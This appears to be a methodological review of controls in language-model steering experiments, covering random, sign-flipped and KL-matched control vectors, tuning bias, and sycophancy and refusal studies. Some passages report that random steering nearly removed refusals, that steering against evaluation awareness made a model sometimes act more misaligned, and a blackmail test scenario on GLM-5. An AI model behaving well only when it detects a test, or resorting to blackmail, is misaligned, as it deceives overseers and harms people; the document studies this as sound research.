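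Random vectors also produced large shifts in F1. For CheXOne, the shifts from all three chosen vectors fell within or near the range produced by the 20 random ones, as did those from MedGemma's image and answer-bias vectors. A vector inside that range has a p-value of at least 0.095, so these results give little evidence that the directions labelled "pneumonia" had an effect specific to pneumonia.

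A random control arm can show that a steering effect is specific to a direction, but that effect may still be useless. The effect of MedGemma's pneumonia-text vector fell outside the range for random vectors, which suggests that its direction mattered. But it didn't improve the diagnosis. When Farina and colleagues set each arm's threshold using separate images, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the steered one 0.885.

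Steering worked best on the third model, NV-Reason. With each arm's own threshold, F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia-text vector and 0.873 with the image vector, and both 95% intervals for the gain excluded zero. But the baseline was very weak, since the unsteered score is the same as the score for calling every image pneumonia. The answer-bias vector also raised the adjusted score, to 0.798, while correctly clearing only 17% of the normal images. Farina and colleagues compared the random vectors only at the fixed threshold, so the random arm doesn't test the gains found with adjusted thresholds. Scoring 20 random vectors with their own thresholds would have tested them.

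### When the control does the damage

In the chest X-ray study, random vectors mimicked the intended effect. A control can also push the result the other way, which makes the chosen direction look better than it is. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature that makes Qwen3 models refuse requests. They ran the model on one example, a request for help with hacking followed by a refusal. They chose the feature that steered best among those active on at least five tokens, then compared it with a "random feature", which was another entry in the dictionary rather than a random direction.

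An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The table gives the share of refusals for four of the comparisons. The mixed set combines harmful requests from several benchmarks with ordinary instructions.

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Random feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe prompts** | | | |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.401 |
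| 1.7B, mixed set | 0.417 | 0.003 | 0.667 |
| 4B, XSTest | 0.685 | 0.023 | 0.950 |
| 4B, mixed set | 0.760 | 0.012 | 0.930 |
| **Safe prompts** | | | |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.183 |
| 1.7B, mixed set | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.106 |
| 4B, XSTest | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.516 |
| 4B, mixed set | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.285 |

Steering with the random feature almost eliminated refusals on unsafe prompts. Refusals on safe prompts could not fall much, because the unsteered models already refused less than 5% of them. He and colleagues conclude that steering with a random feature disrupts the model indiscriminately and that the choice of feature is therefore critical.

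Disruption is a likely explanation, but counting refusal phrases can't confirm it, because a model omits "I'm sorry" both when it writes nonsense and when it gives clear hacking instructions. Nonsense would be ordinary damage, but clear instructions would mean that steering in an arbitrary direction had undone the model's safety training. Telling these apart requires measuring coherence and checking for harmful content, and He and colleagues report neither for this arm.

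The size of the refusal feature's effect also depends on the comparison. On the mixed unsafe prompts, the 4B model refused 17 points more often with the refusal feature than without steering, but 92 points more often than with the random feature. The 75-point difference comes from the damage done by the random feature, which lowered the refusal rate. Subtracting a control's effect makes sense when the control moves the result in the same direction as the real vector, as in the invented example at the start. When the control moves it in the opposite direction, the paper should report all three rates instead.

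The refusal feature may have outperformed the random feature partly because the steering strength suited it. At higher strengths, it too reduced refusals on unsafe prompts to nearly zero. The random feature could reach that point at a lower strength, below the one He and colleagues used. They also don't say how the random feature was chosen or whether there was more than one. If there was only one, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, and the refusal feature was itself the best of several candidates.

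Even so, the refusal feature raised refusals above the unsteered rate in every row of the table, which general disruption would be unlikely to do if it usually removes refusals. This argument is plausible, and steering with about twenty other features at several strengths would test it properly.

### Damage of a particular kind

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used both kinds of control to study a failure in Qwen3 1.7B. They suppressed three features together, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder or the cosmos, and prompted the model with the three everyday tasks and three open-ended questions about its interests. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. One tomato soup recipe listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

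A detector counted outputs with at least two capitalised codes in brackets or any "Vc." followed by a number. These are the results at similar push sizes:

| Arm | Directions or triples | Outputs | With placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen three features | 1 | 72 | 7 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy-of-mind feature alone | 1 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) |
| Unrelated triples | 5 | 360 | 0 |
| Random directions | 50 | 2,400 | 6 (0.25%) |

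None of the five unrelated triples produced the placeholder codes, but they broke between 8.3% and 54.2% of outputs in more ordinary ways, such as repeating a word many times. The chosen triple broke only 4.2% of outputs in these ways. If Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had measured only broken text, they would have had to conclude that the chosen triple was *less* disruptive than others of the same size.

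The random directions provide fairly strong evidence. Each of the 50 directions produced 48 outputs, so a direction would need at least five outputs with codes to match the chosen triple's rate. Only six outputs across all 50 directions had codes, so at most one direction could have reached that rate, and the p-value is either 0.020 or 0.039. The five unrelated triples can't give a p-value below 0.167, even with 360 outputs. Those outputs show that these five rarely or never produce the codes, but a sixth triple might.

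The detector also seems to suit the chosen triple, since it searches for forms that appear in that triple's outputs. Another triple could fail in its own way, and nobody would have written a detector for that failure. The seven outputs also came from only three prompts, and four of the seven came from the recipe prompt. The comparison on that prompt alone was just as lopsided, though, with 4 of 12 outputs for the chosen triple against 2 of 400 for random directions.

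The same study shows why random directions are not a sufficient control by themselves. On Gemma 2 2B, steering towards three features broke 58.3% of the answers to everyday prompts, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%. On Qwen, however, steering towards three unrelated features broke 54.2% of outputs. A large push towards any three learned features could therefore have produced the Gemma result, regardless of their labels.

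### What counts as unrelated

A feature's label is a poor guide to whether the feature is related to the outcome. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet on questions about social bias, abortion and immigration. It ran every feature on every evaluation, so each feature could serve as a comparison for the others. The study does not describe a random-direction arm.

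Most of the features in Anthropic's study were about bias, politics or neutrality. The ones furthest from these subjects were about Asian food, American history, agreement and refusal, but the study didn't designate them as controls. It still found large effects that the features' labels would not predict. Moving the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 on Anthropic's strength scale raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

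The political results were even less expected. Over the same range, a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 percentage points. The anti-abortion feature raised it by 21.6 points, and features for discrimination, political neutrality and left-wing ideology each raised or lowered it by about 25 points. At least four of the other 28 features therefore had a larger effect than the immigration feature, so using those 28 as controls would give it a p-value of at least 5/29, or 0.17.

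The anti-abortion feature would be a poor unrelated-feature control for a study of immigration, because people's views on abortion and immigration tend to go together. Anthropic found similar spillover with prompts. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion. The anti-abortion feature may therefore accurately represent a broader political outlook. The Asian food feature would be a more reasonable control. Using several such features would be better than using one, in case one has an unexpected connection with the outcome.

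Controls matter even more when developers use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers steered against SAE features related to evaluations, and along contrasts between fictional and real scenarios. The model then less often mentioned being in a test, and it sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

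An increase in misbehaviour after steering has at least two explanations. The model may have been hiding bad behaviour when it recognised a test, or steering may have directly weakened its safety training. The second explanation is plausible because He and colleagues found that steering with a random feature nearly eliminated refusals in their models. If unrelated vectors of the same size raise misbehaviour just as much, the experiment gives no particular reason to attribute the increase to test awareness.

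*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary by Smith labelled as AI-generated, reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector aimed at evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led the model to say that it was in a test and not to blackmail anyone. The summary gives no rates, so it justifies little more than checking whether unrelated control vectors have similar effects in other experiments.

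Unrelated control vectors are useful even when they are not neutral, because they help show whether an effect is specific. If a vector about bookshelves changes blackmail behavior as much as a vector about evaluations, the evaluation vector's effect may not be specific to evaluations. Smith's summary suggests that developers should rely less on unrelated vectors because they are not neutral, but leaving them out would hide this problem. It would be better to use many unrelated contrasts and publish the full range of their effects, so readers can see whether the evaluation vector's effect falls outside it.

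## Testing whether the labelled direction caused the effect

Ranking a steering vector among controls is fair only if the controls disturb the model about as much as the vector does, and giving them all the same length doesn't guarantee that. Luo and colleagues designed their audit around this problem. They compared a mean-difference vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 960 controls, adjusting the strength of each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. They set the rules for passing before running the comparison. The vector failed, partly because some of the controls were near-copies of it.

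### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a random vector can disturb a model much less than a learned vector of the same length. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether models can report changes to their own activations, argues that this makes the learned vector look more distinctive than it is. Ferrara proposes adjusting the random vector until it changes the model's output as much as the real intervention does. This takes work for each model, and Ferrara matched the effects for only one of eight models, overshot on another, and used vectors of length one for the other six.

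Luo and colleagues measured the disturbance by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p and q are the unsteered and steered models' probabilities for the next token, and the sum runs over every possible token x. The logarithm measures how much less probable steering made a token, and the formula averages this over all tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities. The divergence is zero if steering changes none of the probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, and steering moved their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the divergence would be 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Luo and colleagues brought every direction to an average divergence between 0.09 and 0.11, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts separate from the sycophancy data.

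For small interventions, a simple approximation shows how this differs from matching length:

κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

κ is the average KL divergence, α is the steering strength and v is a vector of length one. F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction, so vᵀFv is a single number for its sensitivity to v. The formula has α² but no term in α alone, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when α = 0, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses this argument in a proof for diffusion language models, and *FishBack* (2026) gives the same quadratic form for changes in a model's output.

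Suppose the real vector produces four times the divergence of a random vector of equal length. The random vector then needs twice the strength to match it, because doubling the strength α quadruples the divergence κ.

The same approximation shows what remains to be compared after matching. A small push changes the behaviour score s by about α(v·∇s), where ∇s is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Solving the formula above for α and substituting gives

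Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour per unit of general disturbance, which is what a test of specificity should measure. Luo and colleagues searched for each strength using only the neutral prompts, so no direction, real or random, could benefit from a strength chosen for its effect on sycophancy.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that two vectors that disturb a model equally on neutral text may disturb it unequally on the test questions. They used this kind of matching in an experiment that steered three models towards "don't know" responses. On questions the models had answered incorrectly and inconsistently, the real vector raised the share of these responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction at the same KL divergence raised it by 7,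 9 and 1. Slightly unequal disturbance could hardly explain gaps that large, although comparing the real vector with many random directions would give stronger evidence than comparing it with one.

Matching also covers only one level of disturbance. Luo and colleagues confirmed that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the steering strength, but the effect on behaviour didn't follow the formula. We therefore can't use their results at κ ≈ 0.1 to predict the effect of stronger steering.

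### Three families of controls

Luo and colleagues drew 320 controls from each of three families:

- Random directions have independent Gaussian entries, as in an ordinary random-direction arm.
- Main-subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They resemble real activations more closely than random directions do, but have no connection with a particular label.
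- Sign-flipped directions come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector. For each pair, a simulated coin toss decides whether to reverse the subtraction, and the procedure then averages the differences as usual.

If dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, a sign-flipped control is

v_flip = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This keeps the texts, the model and the averaging procedure, and removes only the consistent order of subtraction that gave the real vector its label. For that reason, Luo and colleagues expected it to be the strictest of the three comparisons.

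They steered at layer 28 and tested the model on 128 items. The score measured, in log-odds, how strongly the model preferred the non-sycophantic answer to the competing answer, and the real vector raised it by 4.23 on average. The adjusted p-values in the table account for the use of three families, and the last two columns show how closely the controls aligned with the real vector.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls with a larger effect than 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Spread of cosines with the real vector (standard deviation) | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
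|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Random directions, which contain no information about sycophancy, raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. The strongest of them reached only 2.78, so the rest of the real vector's effect depends on its direction.

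### The p-values and the pass rule

The rank-based p-value for each family of control arms is (1 + number of stronger controls) / (number of controls + 1). This is 1/321 (.0031) for the random and main-subspace families and 5/321 (.0156) for the sign-flipped family.

Luo and colleagues then applied Holm's correction, which makes it harder to pass by luck when there are several tests. It sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The smallest becomes 3 × 1/321 = .00935. The next would be 2 × 1/321 = .0062, but no adjusted value may be lower than the one before it, so it also becomes .00935. The sign-flipped value is the largest and stays at .0156.

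At the .01 threshold, the vector beat the random and main-subspace families but not the sign-flipped one. Four sign-flipped controls were stronger than the vector. If only two had been, the p-value would have been 3/321 and the vector would have passed. Even with four, it would have passed at the conventional 5% threshold.

An initial screen with 100 controls per family could not have met the .01 threshold. Even if no control had beaten the real vector, the adjusted p-value would have been 3 × 1/101, or about .03. Getting below .01 takes at least 300 controls per family.

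The second part of the full pass rule was meant to catch vectors that work on average but do badly on some questions. It compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, with the same figure for each control. For the real vector this was −1.50, so steering lowered the score by at least 1.5 on seven questions. The vector failed this part against all three control families, with adjusted p-values of .969, .872 and .794.

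Luo and colleagues treat that failure as inconclusive because they hadn't measured how often a good vector would pass this part of the test. But the p-value of .969 implies that 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well on the same measure. So whatever its average effect, the sycophancy vector did worse on its worst-affected questions than nearly any random direction.

### When a control resembles the real vector

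Sign flipping was supposed to remove the target, but a quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, which Luo and colleagues call alignment leakage. To see how this happens, suppose every pair of examples gave exactly the same difference. Unless the signs cancelled completely, flipping some of them and averaging would leave a shorter copy of that difference or of its reverse. Increasing the strength until the KL divergence matched would then undo the shortening, so the control would be the real vector or its exact reverse.

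Real pairs agree only partly, and the amount of leakage depends on how much they agree. Let u be the direction of the real vector, rescaled to length one. Across repeated coin tosses, the part of the flipped average along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The whole flipped vector has a typical length of rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate spread of the cosines:

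A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Collecting more pairs doesn't make the controls less like the real vector, because the number of pairs cancels out. If each difference has length 10 and extends 6 along the real direction, A is 0.6 whether there are fifty pairs or five thousand. In the main audit, A was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577.

Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 vectors, from three sets of examples at seven layers each. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98. In the most extreme case, 48% of the flipped vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real vector. All three sets of activations came from two related Qwen series, so leakage could differ in other model families.

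The p-value of .0156 is valid despite the leakage. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the label had no effect, each pair could equally well have been the other way round. The real vector would then be one more result of the coin tosses, equally likely to have any rank among them. This holds even if many of the flipped vectors point almost the same way as the real one.

Leakage limits what the comparison can show. The four flipped vectors that beat the real one had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with it, so they contained most of whatever it contained. Their success shows only that the exact labelling of the pairs wasn't much better than a few very similar labellings, and it is poor evidence that sycophancy had nothing to do with the effect.

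A pass would have been hard to interpret too. In the examples used to build the vector, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so flipping a pair reversed both the word and the attitude. A vector that only made the model say "no" could therefore beat the flipped controls as easily as one that reduced sycophancy. The relabelling test by Gao and colleagues shows how much such a detail can matter. Their vectors had an average standardised effect of 4.94 over random directions with the original answer labels, but about zero with the labels reversed. The effect therefore depended on how the answers were presented, but the original labels alone may not explain it, because the effect was 5.49 and 4.71 in two other answer formats. Drawing the random directions with five different seeds hardly changed these averages.

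### How the effect changes with the angle

Since the 960 controls covered a wide range of angles, Luo and colleagues could also compare each control's effect with its cosine to the real vector. They grouped the controls by cosine and averaged the effects within each group.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
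| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | +1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | +1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | +2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | +3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | +3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | +3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | +4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | +4.23 | 100% |

Direction clearly matters, because controls pointing the opposite way lowered the score, and the exact reverse of the real vector lowered it by 3.90. General disruption can't explain why the effect changed sign at the same level of disturbance. Within the sign-flipped family, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

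The effect depends much less on this particular direction. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the real vector, about 73 degrees away from it, still produced 73% of the effect. Random directions almost never come that close, so outperforming them shows only that the vector works better than directions nearly perpendicular to it. A paper that calls its vector "the sycophancy direction" needs more evidence, because a broad range of directions would have worked almost as well.

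Two other papers reach related conclusions by different methods. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that steering vectors kept 95–100% of their effect after perpendicular vectors were added to them, and gives a proof that behaviour alone can't identify a unique vector. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested 950 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and found that the trained vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the SAE features for the same concepts. A successful steering vector can therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents the concept.

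The table is descriptive because its rows mix three families that differ in more than their angles. Luo and colleagues also chose the angle analysis after seeing the main result. But they recorded the seed and the order of the random draws, so anyone can rebuild all 960 directions and repeat the calculation.

### Could a good vector have passed?

A failed test means little if hardly any vector could pass it. To check how hard their test was to pass, Luo and colleagues made artificial vectors with known cosines to the gradient of the behaviour score. They compared these with 100 controls from each of three families, and counted a cosine as passing when most of its vectors beat the 95th percentile of all three families. The vectors passed only at a cosine of 0.20, and not at 0.15.

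The real sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.154 with the same gradient. A vector with that cosine was unlikely to pass even this easier rule, so the real vector's failure against the sign-flipped family is weak evidence against its label. The comparison with random directions alone is much easier to pass, because a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to beat every control.

They also ran positive controls, cases where a sound test should find an effect. The clearest was steering a model to continue English text in French. For comparison, they included detoxification (making text less offensive), for which they expected a less consistent vector. They fixed the design in advance and tested both on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items and 999 controls per family. The sign-flipped controls now had exactly eight normal and eight reversed pairs in every block of 16.

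Both language vectors passed every part of the rule, including the part about the worst-affected items. Detoxification failed on Qwen but passed on DeepSeek. The rule is therefore strict but can be passed, although it didn't clearly separate the two behaviours.

All three passes depend heavily on the exchangeability assumption. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the results with a sensitivity factor of Γ = 1.10, none of them still passed. This factor usually means that the odds of each pair's order can differ from even by up to 10%, or about 52 to 48. The calculation assumes the least favourable case, so the original passes aren't necessarily wrong, but a slight imbalance in the examples could have produced them.

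### Wrong users and correct users

Even a vector that beats every control may have a different effect from the one in its label. A less sycophantic model should correct a user who is wrong and still agree with one who is right. A vector that just makes the model disagreeable would also improve the score when users are wrong, so an experiment that includes only those users can't distinguish the two effects.

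Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 science facts. For each fact, they wrote one prompt in which the user asserted a wrong answer and another in which the user asserted the correct one. They used vectors from an earlier fact-checking experiment on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They scored each model by its preference among complete answer choices and by the length-adjusted probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations.

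When the user was wrong, steering raised the score for the correct answer on both models under both scoring methods. A paper that reported only those results would show four successes out of four. When the user was right, three of the four scores fell by more than the 0.10 limit Luo and colleagues had set. Those three results look more like a general tendency to contradict the user than a better grasp of the facts.

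The exception was Qwen with complete answer choices, but the higher score there didn't produce more correct answers. When users were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, a difference of one fact out of 64. The result also failed the specificity rule, with adjusted p-values of .050 against the main-subspace controls and .081 against the sign-flipped controls.

In the fact-checking experiment, the effects had already carried over poorly to new data. On 1,024 new items, steering moved Qwen's average preference in the intended direction, and the reversed vector moved it the other way. The preference results for DeepSeek did not pass the tests, and a vector for Gemma 3 27B moved the preference in the wrong direction. The accuracy results failed the tests on all three models.

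Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use "specificity" for a separate question, whether steering changes only the intended property and leaves related behaviour alone. Comparison with random directions can't settle it, because a vector for contradicting people differs from a random direction just as much as a vector for honesty does. The test needs cases where the intended behaviour and the likely side effect would produce different answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning by also testing steered models on rules they already handle well. Steering that seemed to repair faulty reasoning often favoured one answer label everywhere.

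A vector's effect can also depend on which answer was more probable before steering. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a vector built to favour correct answers did so on Gemma 3 4B when the correct answer was already more probable, but favoured the wrong answer when that was more probable. Reporting results separately for questions the unsteered model gets right and wrong would reveal this.

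### Free answers and a failed judge

Luo and colleagues also had the models answer freely and asked three people to rate the text, because scores for fixed answers don't show what a model would write. Steering led DeepSeek to give wrong users the correct fact in 11 more cases out of 64 (17.2 percentage points), without making it worse with correct users. Qwen gave the correct fact for one more question. Only Qwen had passed the wrong-user and correct-user test on fixed choices, and only DeepSeek passed it on free text, so two papers that each used one of these measures would have reached opposite conclusions.

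The raters scored every steered and unsteered answer but only 600 of the answers produced with control directions. Luo and colleagues had planned to have an LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, score the rest, provided that its F1 against the human ratings, averaged over the rating categories, was at least .80. It reached .562. The raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so unclear rating instructions probably don't explain the judge's low F1.

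Human ratings support the claim that DeepSeek corrected more users. But because the study used the judge's 246,528 labels only for description, it can't show that this vector worked better than controls with the same KL divergence. Nearly all the answers also hit the 64-token limit, so the ratings don't cover longer writing.

### The protocol in six steps

The main audit covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, with vectors built in one way. The transfer tests add other models, but only one layer of each. The paper is a recent preprint, so other teams have had little time to check it. The procedure is easier to generalise than the numerical results, because most of its steps guard against errors that could occur with any steering vector.

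1. Choose neutral prompts that are separate from the test data, and fix the number of tokens and the target KL divergence. Without this, one direction may simply disturb the model more than another.
2. Find the strength for every direction, real and control, using only those prompts. This keeps the experimenter from tuning the real vector to the result.
3. Record each control's cosine with the real vector and plot its effect against that cosine. A flat curve near the real vector means that many other directions would work about as well.
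4. For controls built from the same examples, report A and the full range of cosines, so that readers can see how much of the target the controls still contain.
5. Test separate claims separately: whether the score changed, whether the vector beat its controls, whether the reversed vector had the opposite effect and whether more answers became correct. Don't average over models or layers.
6. Before concluding that a vector failed, make artificial vectors of known quality and find out how good one must be to pass.

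Luo and colleagues require steps 1–3 and 5 for a claim that steering worked, and steps 4 and 6 for a claim that it didn't. Their protocol leaves out the comparison between cases where the user is wrong and cases where the user is correct, although that test exposed a problem none of the random controls could have found. Teams studying sycophancy should add it, and those studying other behaviours should look for a similar pair of cases.

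The full audit took 962 steered runs of the test set, one for each control plus the real vector and its reverse. The cosines and A require only the saved activations and vectors, and Luo and colleagues' scripts compute them in under a minute on an ordinary processor. A team that can run only twenty controls can therefore still report how closely each one resembles the real vector.

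## Tuning and scoring every arm alike

Luo and colleagues chose every steering strength on neutral prompts, which kept them from favouring the real vector. To measure a vector's best performance, researchers usually have to tune it on the target behaviour, because many vectors work at only a few layers and strengths. If they tune on the test prompts, the reported effect will be too large. If they tune the vector but not the prompt or the random directions, the comparison will favour steering even when every score is accurate.

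### How choosing the best setting inflates a score

Suppose a vector produces the target behaviour in 60% of outputs at each of 14 strengths, so that all 14 are equally good. On 50 test prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. Some of the 14 rates will be too high by chance, and a researcher who reports the best one reports the luckiest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected size of the largest of k errors, in standard errors, is

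E(k) = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is smaller than x. Raising Φ(x) to the power k − 1 gives the probability that all the other errors are smaller than x. For 14 settings the result is about 1.7, so the researcher would report 72% on average, although no strength actually does better than 60%.

| Settings tried | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected report if the truth is 60% (50 prompts) |
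|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 66% |
| 14 | 1.70 | 72% |
| 45 | 2.2 | 75% |
| 110 | 2.5 | 78% |

The excess is usually smaller in practice. All settings are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two is ρ, the excess shrinks to E(k)·√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Settings also differ in quality, and one that is far better than the rest needs little luck to score highest. Subtracting 1.7 standard errors from a published score is therefore not a reliable correction.

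Adding a random-direction arm doesn't remove the bias from tuning on the test prompts. If the researcher picks the real vector's best strength on those prompts and then runs one random vector at that strength, the real vector will be about 12 points ahead on average, even if the two are equally effective. A reader would take that gap as evidence that the effect is specific to the real vector.

### Freezing the settings before the test

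The remedy is to use different examples for building the vector, choosing its settings and testing it. AxBench does this on a small scale, with five instructions for choosing the strength and five for the score. Raj used larger splits and a fixed order, shown here with the numbers of sycophancy questions:

1. Build a vector at every layer from 900 questions.
2. Choose the layer on 300 validation questions. Raj compared α = −1 with α = +1 at every layer, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 in a window of nine layers around the best one. The layer with the largest combined gain in both directions won.
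3. Choose the strength at that layer, using the same validation questions and a limit on the loss of other abilities.
4. Freeze both choices and test them on 300 new questions. A failure does not reopen the search.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same behaviour questions. Separate questions for each step would give a cleaner estimate of the gain from tuning the strength, but the final test is valid either way because its questions were not used to make any choice.

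The limit in step 3 covers three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). For each strength, Raj computed a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark. A strength was allowed only if

min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where L_k is the lower end of the interval for benchmark k and ε is a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed strengths, Raj took the one with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if no other strength qualified.

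The behavioural gains barely changed in the final test. Across 109 frozen settings, the average gain in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on validation data and 0.124 on test data. Raj measured probabilities instead of counting answers, and most behaviours had far more than 50 questions, so luck affected the choice of setting less than in the invented example.

The limits on lost ability held up less well. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases. With the 1-point limit, only 24 cases had a nonzero allowed strength, and nine of those (37.5%) passed both the behaviour test and the limit on new benchmark questions. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 such cases passed both (72.7%), and with the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did (76.8%).

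Some of the failures at 1 point probably come from noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers from wrong to right and another 4% from right to wrong. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.08 / 1500), or about 0.7 points. The confidence interval then extends more than a point below zero, so a harmless steering strength fails the 1-point limit unless the test uses more questions.

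At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, performance also fell on tests that the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though Raj used only 64 of the problems and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose by 6.6%. A paper can therefore claim that steering lowers scores by at most 3 points on three named benchmarks, but not that it leaves the model's abilities intact.

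### Equal search budgets

Tuning on one part of the data and testing on another removes the inflation in scores, but a method that was tuned over more settings still has an advantage. If a team tries 110 settings for steering and only one prompt, the gap between the two test scores will partly reflect the difference in tuning.

For prompting, it works better to set the tuning budget in model outputs than in settings. A steering search that tests 110 settings on 50 validation questions uses 5,500 outputs, enough to test 110 prompts on the same number of questions. Few teams would need that many prompts, but 14 rewordings of one sentence cover much less variety than 14 steering strengths between 0.2 and 5. A reasonable search would vary the position of the request, the number of examples and the level of detail, and stop when the validation score no longer improves. The recipe card should give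 the number of outputs used for each arm.

How much to tune random vectors depends on the claim being tested. Raj ran 20 random vectors at each frozen setting of layer and strength, without tuning them. The real vectors gained 0.124 on average, while the random ones averaged close to zero. This shows that the vectors' direction mattered at those settings.

Random vectors can have an average effect near zero even when their individual effects are sizeable, so the average can't tell us how well one of them could do after the same search. A vector that lowers the score at α = 1 will often raise it at α = −1, and a search would find the favourable sign. If the claim is that the whole procedure, including tuning, finds something that an arbitrary direction lacks, each random vector needs its own search on the validation data. With 110 settings and 20 random vectors, this takes 2,200 extra runs.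 A grid of 15 settings would take only 300, so a smaller search for the real vector also makes fair controls practical.

### Can geometry shorten the search?

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to cut the search by choosing layers from the activations already collected to build the vector. At each layer, they projected the examples with and without the behaviour onto the steering vector and measured how well the two groups separated:

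d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½ [var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)])

P⁺ and P⁻ are the projections of the two groups. A gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives d′ = 4.

Hundia and colleagues compared two searches for the best steering settings, testing five behaviours on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The full search covered 22 layers and five strengths and took 110 steered runs for each behaviour, while a search of only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15. On multiple-choice questions, the short search achieved a median of 97% of the full search's gain over the unsteered model. The single layer with the highest d′ achieved 83%.

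In free text, the result depended on the activations used to build the vector:

| Activations used | Highest-d′ layer only | Best of the top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

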